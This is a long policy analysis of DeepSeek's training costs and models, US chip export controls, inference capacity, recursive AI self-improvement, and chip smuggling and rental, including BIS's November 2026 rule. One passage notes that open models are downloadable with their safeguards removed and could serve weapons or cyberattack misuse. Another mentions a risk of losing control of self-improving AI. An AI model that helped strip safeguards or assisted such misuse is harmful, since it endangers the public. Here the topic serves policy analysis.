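The main run's 2.664 million chip-hours are 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip averaged between 343 and 386 trillion operations a second. That is 35 to 39 percent of an H800's peak at 16 bits. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the peak is twice as high and the same rates are only 17 to 20 percent of it. Neither percentage is unusually high, so the cluster could have finished the main run in 54 days, as DeepSeek claims, without hidden chips. The calculation does not show how many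 other chips DeepSeek used for experiments.

DeepSeek reports the cost of R1 separately in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, and preparing training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $295,000 at the same rental price. That is only 5 percent of V3's total because DeepSeek started from the finished V3. The R1 total also leaves out trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on A100s.

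### Where the savings came from

The main reason for V3's low cost is a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek split a large part of most layers into 256 small blocks, called experts. For each token, the model uses eight of these, plus one additional expert that it uses for every token. It doesn't use the other experts for that token, though they still take up memory.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times V3's total, and performed no better. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, but Llama, unlike V3, uses all its parameters for every token. Zhao and colleagues count 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama, nearly ten times as many as for V3. Almost all of V3's saving in chip-hours therefore comes from doing less arithmetic per token rather than from running the chips more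 efficiently.

Comparing V3 with Llama also makes V3 look more exceptional than it was, because other developers had already adopted mixture of experts. Google used it for machine translation in 2020, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones is faster and halves the memory they take up. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can push the values scaled with it towards zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale. It also moved running totals into more precise storage after every 128 additions, because the H800 keeps too few digits when it adds up 8-bit products. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training.

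Another method saves memory when the model runs. A language model stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. V3 compresses this data to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that means 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

None of these three methods made up for a weakness the export rules had forced on the H800. Zhao and colleagues write that Nvidia slowed only the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, and its main links.

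The slower links did matter for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, and each token's data had to travel to its experts and back. Left alone, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek responded in several ways:

- It wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets the chips compute on one batch while another batch's data is in transit.
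- It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic.
- It limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced the traffic between servers.
- It avoided splitting single matrix multiplications across several chips during training, a common technique that needs fast links.

Fortune (2026) suggests that the export controls may have helped companies like DeepSeek by forcing them to work efficiently, and quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, making a similar point. The work on communication is consistent with this explanation, but mixture of experts, which saved far more, fits it poorly because Google developed its version without any embargo. ICLE also points out that engineers working on such savings have less time for other work.

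### The dispute over V3

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that export controls cannot completely prevent a targeted country from developing models near the frontier. V3 does show this, but few supporters of the controls had promised complete prevention. Showing that the controls failed would require knowing how good DeepSeek's models would have been without them.

Supporters replied that the controls had barely begun to take effect. Under the 2022 rule, DeepSeek could legally buy H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. V3 therefore tested that rule, not the stricter one that had since replaced it, which stopped further sales but left DeepSeek with the chips it had. In *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*, McKay summarizes Amodei's view that DeepSeek got tens of thousands of high-end chips before the restrictions tightened. DeepSeek is also suspected of having some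 chips it could not have bought legally, which would point to weak enforcement instead.

The controls may already have had an effect when DeepSeek built V3. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they built for V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the policies, but the chip controls are the obvious candidate.

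Amodei made a different argument in a January 2025 essay. He called V3 "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, in passages quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. According to DatacenterDynamics, he reasoned that training costs fall about fourfold a year, so by the time of V3 a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse by a further factor of two, so about an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal.

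The figures are roughly consistent with Amodei's account. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's stated cost was a little under a fifth of that, and if it cost $45 million, V3's was an eighth. But "a few" tens of millions covers a wide range, and no outsider can check the figure. Amodei also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for tighter chip controls.

Even if Amodei is right that costs fall fourfold each year, that does not settle whether the controls work, because the fall also helps a company with few chips, as the efficiency objection claims. His main answer to critics was that V3 had not closed the gap. According to BGR, he compared it to American models that were seven to ten months older.

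DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". ChinaTalk published the interview in English in November 2024, a month before the release of V3, which made the company famous, so he was not explaining away a disappointment or answering the debate that followed. His statement is compatible with Amodei's cost curve, and even with legally bought H800s, since a company can have enough chips for one good model and too few for the next.

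### The later models

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the gap between closed and open models "appears to be widening". It blamed this partly on open developers using too little compute for post-training, and raised its own post-training budget to more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training, up from 0.2 percent for V3. It also attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less training compute than the leading closed models. DeepSeek was still serving its models on H800s, more than two years after it could last buy them legally.

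DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, in April 2026, and a new Flash model, V4.1, in September. The sizes and token counts come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and the last column is calculated from them with the usual formula.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
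| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek has made considerable efficiency gains. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests, although its main run took about a quarter less compute than V3's. Five months after V4-Pro, V4.1-Flash did about as well with less than half the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about sevenfold, though this extrapolates from two models and DeepSeek's own tests.

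DeepSeek's largest training run grew much more slowly than those of the leaders. V4-Pro came 16 months after V3 and took three times as much compute. The increase would have been more than eightfold if DeepSeek had matched the recent pace for the world's largest models, which is fivefold a year. V4-Pro's main run falls just short of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, although post-training may have pushed the model's total above it.

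DeepSeek also kept reducing the memory and communication its models need. For long texts, V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, not counting a small buffer for the most recent tokens, while V3 stored 70 kilobytes. For V4, DeepSeek wrote new communication code and calculated that each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to support 6.1 trillion operations per second. It told chipmakers that increasing link speed beyond that ratio brings diminishing returns. This supports BIS's decision in 2023 to stop relying on link speed to restrict training.

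### Huawei chips and the price of V4-Pro

DeepSeek tested the new communication code on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei said DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post described the two companies' cooperation as mainly about running the model, and reported that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training.

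DeepSeek said V4-Pro cost customers up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", as Baptista reported for Reuters. V4-Pro uses only 3.8 times as many parameters for each token, so the extra computation accounts for only part of the price difference. DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered large numbers of its Ascend 950 systems in the second half of 2026. But as Capacity notes, US restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many of those systems Huawei can produce, so the controls also restrict the supply of substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

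DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

### How its models compare with the frontier

DeepSeek estimated in April 2026 that V4-Pro trailed the best models by about three to six months in reasoning. In DeepSeek's internal tests on multi-step agent tasks, V4-Pro outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, both from the previous autumn.

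DeepSeek makes bolder claims for V4.1-Flash. It says the model matches closed frontier models on "the vast majority of benchmarks" and can complete over 95 percent of real-world tasks. The second claim is hard to test because nobody has a list of such tasks. In the same paper, DeepSeek concedes that much larger models are still ahead on scientific work that requires expert knowledge, and that the best closed systems are clearly better overall with images. Public benchmarks tend to make open models look better than they are, so the true gap is probably wider than DeepSeek's scores suggest.

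### Which readings the later record favors

Later evidence best supports Liang's account. DeepSeek has since blamed a lack of compute for gaps in V3.2's knowledge and for the price of V4-Pro, and its training runs have grown slowly by industry standards. A lack of money may now be limiting DeepSeek too. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek and other small Chinese developers are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise funds, while Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips.

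The later models also fit Amodei's view that V3 was one step in a steady trend. DeepSeek kept finding large savings, and by its own account it still trailed the leaders. But this record supports part of the efficiency objection equally well, because those savings let a company with few chips keep releasing models that would have led the field some months earlier.

The argument that the controls had barely begun to constrain DeepSeek is right about V3's processors, but it implied that DeepSeek would fall further behind once its old chips became inadequate. That had not clearly happened by April 2026. Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind, and DeepSeek put V4-Pro three to six months behind. These estimates come from rivals using different tests, so they don't show that the gap narrowed, but they don't suggest that it grew either. Better methods, distillation, or access to undisclosed chips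 could explain this.

The claim that the controls failed outright is the hardest to defend, because a lack of chips forced DeepSeek to price its best model so high, which would be unlikely if the controls had not affected the company. Four years after the first rule, though, the controls had not kept DeepSeek from releasing models within months of the frontier, so a narrower version of the claim holds.

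DeepSeek's papers cannot show how much better its models would have been if it had had all the chips it wanted, or whether it would still have worked as hard on efficiency. Its next flagship model should be more informative than V3 if DeepSeek really trains it on Huawei chips and again publishes the number of chips and hours used.

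## What compute decides once a model's weights are free

A country that cannot buy advanced chips can still download an open-weight model and avoid the cost of training one. This is the weak point in the case for withholding chips. But the country needs chips to run the model, and its supply limits how many copies can run at once, how long each copy can reason about a problem and how many people the model can serve.

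### How much text a chip can produce

At about 2 FLOP per active parameter, DeepSeek's V3 needs 2 × 3.7 × 10^10 = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token it reads or writes. At 30 percent of its 16-bit peak, an H100 can process

(0.3 × 9.895 × 10^14) ÷ (7.4 × 10^10) ≈ 4,000 tokens a second

and 758 H100s, the legal limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access, can process about 3 million.

That comes to about 260 billion tokens a day. If each answer takes 500 tokens, the 758 chips can produce 525 million answers a day. If the model reasons for 50,000 tokens before each answer, they can produce only about 5 million.

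These figures are upper limits, and limited memory makes the real ones much lower when texts are long. V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so one copy needs at least nine H100s. An operator with 16 H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and loading the weights leaves 609 for data about conversations in progress. V3 stores about 7 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, so about 87 such conversations fit at once.

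To write the next token in each of the 87 conversations, the chips have to read almost everything in their memory, because the conversations together use nearly all of the model's experts. The 16 chips can read 53.6 terabytes a second, enough to do this about 42 times a second. They therefore write at most 42 × 87 ≈ 3,650 tokens a second, or about 230 per chip instead of 4,000. If each conversation were 2,000 tokens long, over 4,000 conversations would fit in memory, and arithmetic speed would again be the limit.

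Long reasoning and long tasks therefore depend more on memory than on the processing speed that TPP measures. Better methods also reduce the memory needed. V4.1-Flash stores about one-eightieth as much data per token of a long text as V3 does, so the same chips can hold many more conversations at once.

### Two owners of the same weights

The US has roughly 16 times as many chips as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If both countries downloaded the same model, the US could run 16 times as many copies, or let each copy reason 16 times as long.

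Longer reasoning can make the same weights perform better. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), research suggests that using ten times the inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. The gains are largest where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people a long time.

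Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, also considers how many copies of a model its developer can run on the day it is finished. Amodei estimates that the chips that trained a frontier model can then run "millions" of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stolen or published weights are then worth less too, because whoever gets them for free still has to pay to run them. In February 2025, Ord wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference would lower the importance of open-weight models, but by October he had softened this to "somewhat lower".

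More inference makes chips more valuable, but it may also make them harder to control. A large training run usually needs thousands of closely linked chips, whereas 48 separate groups of 16 H100s could serve V3 about as well as one cluster of 768. Ord therefore expects export controls, data center monitoring and checks on cloud customers to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

Withholding chips from China also does little to limit the use of Chinese models elsewhere, although it does restrict what Chinese companies can run themselves. Bresnick and his co-authors point out that China cannot make enough advanced AI chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. But customers abroad don't need Chinese chips, because American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks run Chinese models on American chips for users around the world. Some of this use also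 earns revenue for the Chinese developers.

### Uses that need many copies and uses that need few

The protection chip controls give depends on how much inference a harmful use takes. The table applies the V3 figures to four invented workloads. The last column assumes every copy is working on a 100,000-token text.

| Workload | Tokens | H100s needed if arithmetic is the limit | H100s needed if memory is the limit |
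|---|---|---|---|
| One person gets dangerous instructions in a day | 1 million | 16, to hold one copy | 16, to hold one copy |
| Hackers attack 100,000 networks in a week, using 10 million tokens on each | 1 trillion | 410 | 7,300 |
| Police scan 10,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a billion people | 10 trillion a day | 29,000 | Does not apply, since the texts are short |
| 100 million office workers each use 1 million tokens a day | 100 trillion a day | 290,000 | 5.1 million |

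Chip controls offer almost no protection against the person in the first row. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs, 16 H100s rent for $32 an hour. Even at the speed of one of the 87 conversations, they would generate a million tokens in under seven hours, for about $210. A smaller model might need only one chip. The person could also easily avoid the model's safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* notes that anyone willing to rent the compute can download leading Chinese open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the safeguards removed. Security researchers also use these versions to look for weaknesses without depending on a company's cloud service.

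Longer reasoning makes this kind of misuse easier. A company with millions of users can't afford a thousand times the usual inference on every request, but someone with a single question can. Ord gives the example of a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. If extra inference improves the answers, weaker models become good enough for the purpose, which gives that person more models to choose from.

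Cyber operations fall in between. A criminal group might struggle to acquire 7,300 H100s unnoticed, though 410 would be much easier. A large state would have little trouble getting either number. CSIS judged that China, despite having much less compute overall, had enough chips to match a leading American training run, which then used about 100,000. If those chips were as good as H100s, they could complete the week-long attack in the table in about 12 hours, even at the memory-limited speed. A shortage might still stop China from running many such attacks continuously while also training new models.

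A government can also give its army and intelligence services first claim on the country's chips. The shortage would then mostly affect companies and the public, who also need the most inference. Chip controls would therefore probably do more to slow the spread of AI through China's economy than to keep its security services from using a free model. BIS, however, justified the controls mainly by what those services might do. Mass surveillance is a partial exception because it takes so much inference, but police could use a smaller model to pick out the few messages worth a closer look.

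### Compute as an input to research

Free weights give a rival today's model, but building the next one takes more chips, mostly for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, cites similar proportions for the open OLMo 3 models.

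Research now also takes more inference, because researchers have AI models write and test their code. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) posted an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. At $2 per chip-hour, $600 a day would rent 12 H100s around the clock, though this comparison is rough because it depends on how OpenAI prices its own models.

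Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security argues in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that these uses of compute reinforce each other. She writes that the country with the most compute can train the best models, deploy them at scale and run the experiments that lead to better methods. She expects this cycle to make it increasingly difficult for others to catch up. But she warns that the American lead may be short-lived, because limited energy supplies are holding back data centers in the United States while China invests heavily in its own chips.

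A company can also turn inference directly into better weights. It lets a model work on problems for a long time, trains a new model to give the resulting answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through possible moves, and trained on the results. After 36 hours it was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it played at a professional level even without searching.

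Ord thinks the same method might work for language models but doubts it will be easy, since progress could stall early or each round could take too long. If it does work, a free model would give anyone a useful starting point, but the number of rounds a developer could run would depend on its chips.

### Whether self-improvement makes a lead last

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to help build better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, treats it as a spectrum. Developers have used AI for years to write code and run their chips more efficiently. Full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is at the far end. Rhodium judges that this is not yet possible but may be near. It thinks the dispute over chip controls is largely about whether the first country to reach full self-improvement would gain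 a decisive lead, or whether the effects would appear gradually.

On one side, according to Rhodium, Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls argue that the United States has only a limited time to use its lead in compute before full self-improvement arrives, perhaps within months, and that any delay in tightening the controls could lose that lead to China. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" in frontier models. In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei wrote that its success made the controls more important.

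Amodei also fears what self-improving AI could do in American hands. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress set speed limits to prevent this. He doesn't want to stop AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the first part of the essay, he asked governments to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The two demands are connected because, as Rhodium Group explains the argument, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement could double the American advantage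 in compute in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times.

By contrast, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others regard self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. If no sudden leap is coming, a few months' lead matters much less, and the long-term drawbacks of the controls matter more. Huang argues that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to replace American chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on them. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reported that he told Congress the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

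According to IBTimes UK's *We Cannot Make the Same Mistake*, Huang told Congress that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. So he and Amodei both want an American lead in compute, but they disagree about how much China should be able to buy, and each has a commercial interest in his answer.

### How strong the feedback is now

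Cunningham and his co-authors tried to calculate whether AI research has begun to speed itself up. They ask when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Better methods produce more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find better methods. Progress becomes self-sustaining if

r × p × c > 1

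where r is the percentage gain in efficiency that developers eventually get from 1 percent more research effort, p is the proportional gain in research effort from a model one point higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and c measures how many points more efficient methods add.

They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at 6.5, which means a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. The product then exceeds 1 if p is more than about 0.15, so each additional point has to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by that much.

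The economists estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the model Anthropic was selling in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. The economists think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that the gain in total research output is smaller still, because research also depends on things other than labor.

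They conclude that progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but is close. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI has guessed, and research effort still triples, then r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the current gain. They also expect the gain per point to be rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

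Forecasts vary just as widely. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent.

### Who would gain from an acceleration

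Below the threshold, a developer with ten times its rival's research resources should stay ahead by a roughly constant factor, if neither learns from the other. Above it, the more advanced developer also improves faster, so the capability gap keeps growing until something else runs short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* warns that small differences in technical skill could then give some companies or countries much more power than others.

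Chips are among the things most likely to run short. AI researchers may propose ideas faster than a company can test them, and some methods work only in very large training runs. In an extreme version of the economists' model, better methods stop helping once training compute becomes the limit. A shortage of chips would make runaway acceleration less likely but a lead in chips more valuable. If chips mattered little, acceleration could be faster, but a rival with few chips and a good open model might start the same process. Anthropic's case is strongest between these extremes, where research speeds up a great deal but still needs many chips.

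An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. AI is best at improving things that a computer can check, such as the speed of code, and some of these have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Models might improve quickly at programming and mathematics while the wider economy changes slowly. That would weaken the claim that the winner gains a decisive lead in everything, though an advantage in programming alone could matter a great deal for cyberattacks and defense.

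A lead from self-improvement also depends on secrecy. Ord points out that a company could use inference to keep improving its best model in secret. Rivals would then be downloading models far behind the real frontier, and would need their own chips to close the gap. If the new weights leaked, the company's remaining advantage would be its chips.

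## Rented and smuggled chips

An advantage in chips lasts only while rivals cannot get the same chips elsewhere. By 2026 Chinese companies had four sources of AI compute: chips made in China, foreign chips bought legally, smuggled chips, and chips rented abroad. Smuggling had always broken US law, but renting was generally legal, or at least BIS treated it as legal, until November 2026.

### How much compute China smuggles and rents

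Researchers who add up China's compute convert each chip into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Like TPP, this measure doesn't account for memory or the links between chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. Epoch AI lowered this number to account for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, and got 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volumes they handle, and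 gave 700,000.

The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The share of smuggling that is discovered is mostly a guess. Epoch AI assumed it was between 10 and 80 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Official evidence covers much less. US prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have also confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with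 large-scale smuggling. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

Estimates of rented compute vary more in the share than in the amount:

| Estimate | Total compute (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, April 2026 | 2.8 million | More than a third | Counted, but very uncertain |
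| Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 | About 2 million, implied by its shares | Not counted | 660,000, or about a third |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million | About 1 million, or nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million, implied by its shares | About 1.2 million, or a fifth | Not stated separately |

The shares cited from the Institute for Progress come from Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, and the totals come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the same research. A fifth of 4.6 million is about 900,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. That is more than Epoch AI's figure for ten months earlier but a smaller share, because the total had grown faster. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell between April and November after it built a new model of China's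 total compute, so the drop doesn't mean companies were renting less. Between January and October, data centers with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam.

Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, though it asks readers to treat its numbers as illustrative.

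Rented chips are also unusually easy to find. Epoch AI tracks overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants, and three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the compute in its data. The data may miss smaller rentals, but a government trying to cut off most of the known supply would have to deal with only a few owners.

### How scarce restricted chips are

Chinese companies would evidently use far more foreign compute if they could get it. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to records the House of Representatives disclosed in November. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute Chinese companies had abroad.

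Black-market prices also suggest scarcity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, which sells for about $600,000 elsewhere, recently fetched $2.8 million in China. At that price, a given budget buys about a fifth as much. The average premium is much lower because most of China's compute doesn't come from the black market. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, so a given budget would buy about three-eighths less.

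### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100, includes the B200 and B300, which US rules bar from China. According to ChinaTalk, Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has concluded that six leading models from four Chinese developers carry the "fingerprint" of Blackwell chips.

This is one analyst's technical inference, and no developer disclosure or official finding supports it. Nvidia also sells weaker Blackwell workstation cards that comply with the export rules, so the traces point to restricted chips only if they are specific to the data-center versions. Even then, they cannot show whether a developer used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad, which was generally legal when it trained these models.

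The White House has made the narrower claim that Moonshot used Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand. Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot later discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models. If those were B200s, 8,000 of them would total 288 million TPP, 24 times the limit BIS set in November.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

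BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The new rule therefore requires a license to send chips to any data center abroad that the seller knows will give companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5 access to more than 12 million TPP.

The limit applies to the total computing power a data center rents to all such customers. Suppose a Malaysian data center rents 400 H100s to one Chinese company and 400 to another. Neither customer exceeds the limit alone, but the total is 12.7 million TPP, so anyone who sells that data center additional advanced chips needs a license. BIS also adds up capacity across data centers that pool their work over a network.

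The rules also cover access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a seller may need a license if it has reason to know that a data center's non-Chinese customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. Read literally, that could include a European developer that only sells Chinese firms access to its chatbot.

In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Sellers now have to find out how a data center checks its customers, including whether any of them has Chinese owners or is under Chinese control. If the data center refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Failing to ask is therefore a risk under the new rule, whereas the supercomputer rule of 2022 gave sellers little reason to ask.

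If a data center starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that data centers American companies run abroad are not exempt. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license to continue. VOA gives the deadline as February 17, 2027.

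The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil targets smuggling and applies whatever the buyer plans to do with the chips. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries unacceptable, and the commerce secretary can add other countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller sends BIS monthly reports identifying the parties, the destination and the number of chips. Holland & Knight also describes a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, which other law firms' summaries do not mention.

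The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer or packaging company can show otherwise. It has now removed some of the ways to show this when the designer is based in China, one of the five countries or certain other places. Unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer, the manufacturer generally needs a license to ship the chip anywhere. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers will also face immediate disruption because they cannot qualify as "authorized".

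### What a developer can train under the limit

The limit, about 758 H100s, comes to fewer than five racks of 72 B200s each. At 40 percent of their peak, 758 H100s perform

758 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second

or about 2.6 × 10^22 a day.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 127 days |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | A little over a year |
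| A model at the American state laws' threshold | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

Without a license, a Chinese developer could therefore rent enough chips to reproduce V3 in four months, but not enough to train a frontier model in any useful time. The limit is also low enough to restrict large inference services.

Better training methods will gradually weaken this limit, as they do the fixed thresholds in AI laws. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then in about 3.1 years the same 127 days will be enough to train a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

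### Recommender systems and American data centers

BIS does not require a license for computing power that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system", software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. The system must not generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS.

This exception could matter a great deal in Johor. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites there, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer that has a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the customer is probably ByteDance. The chips that rank videos can also train language models, so BIS would need to check what the chips are computing. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, said that a broad reading could make the exception a very large loophole.

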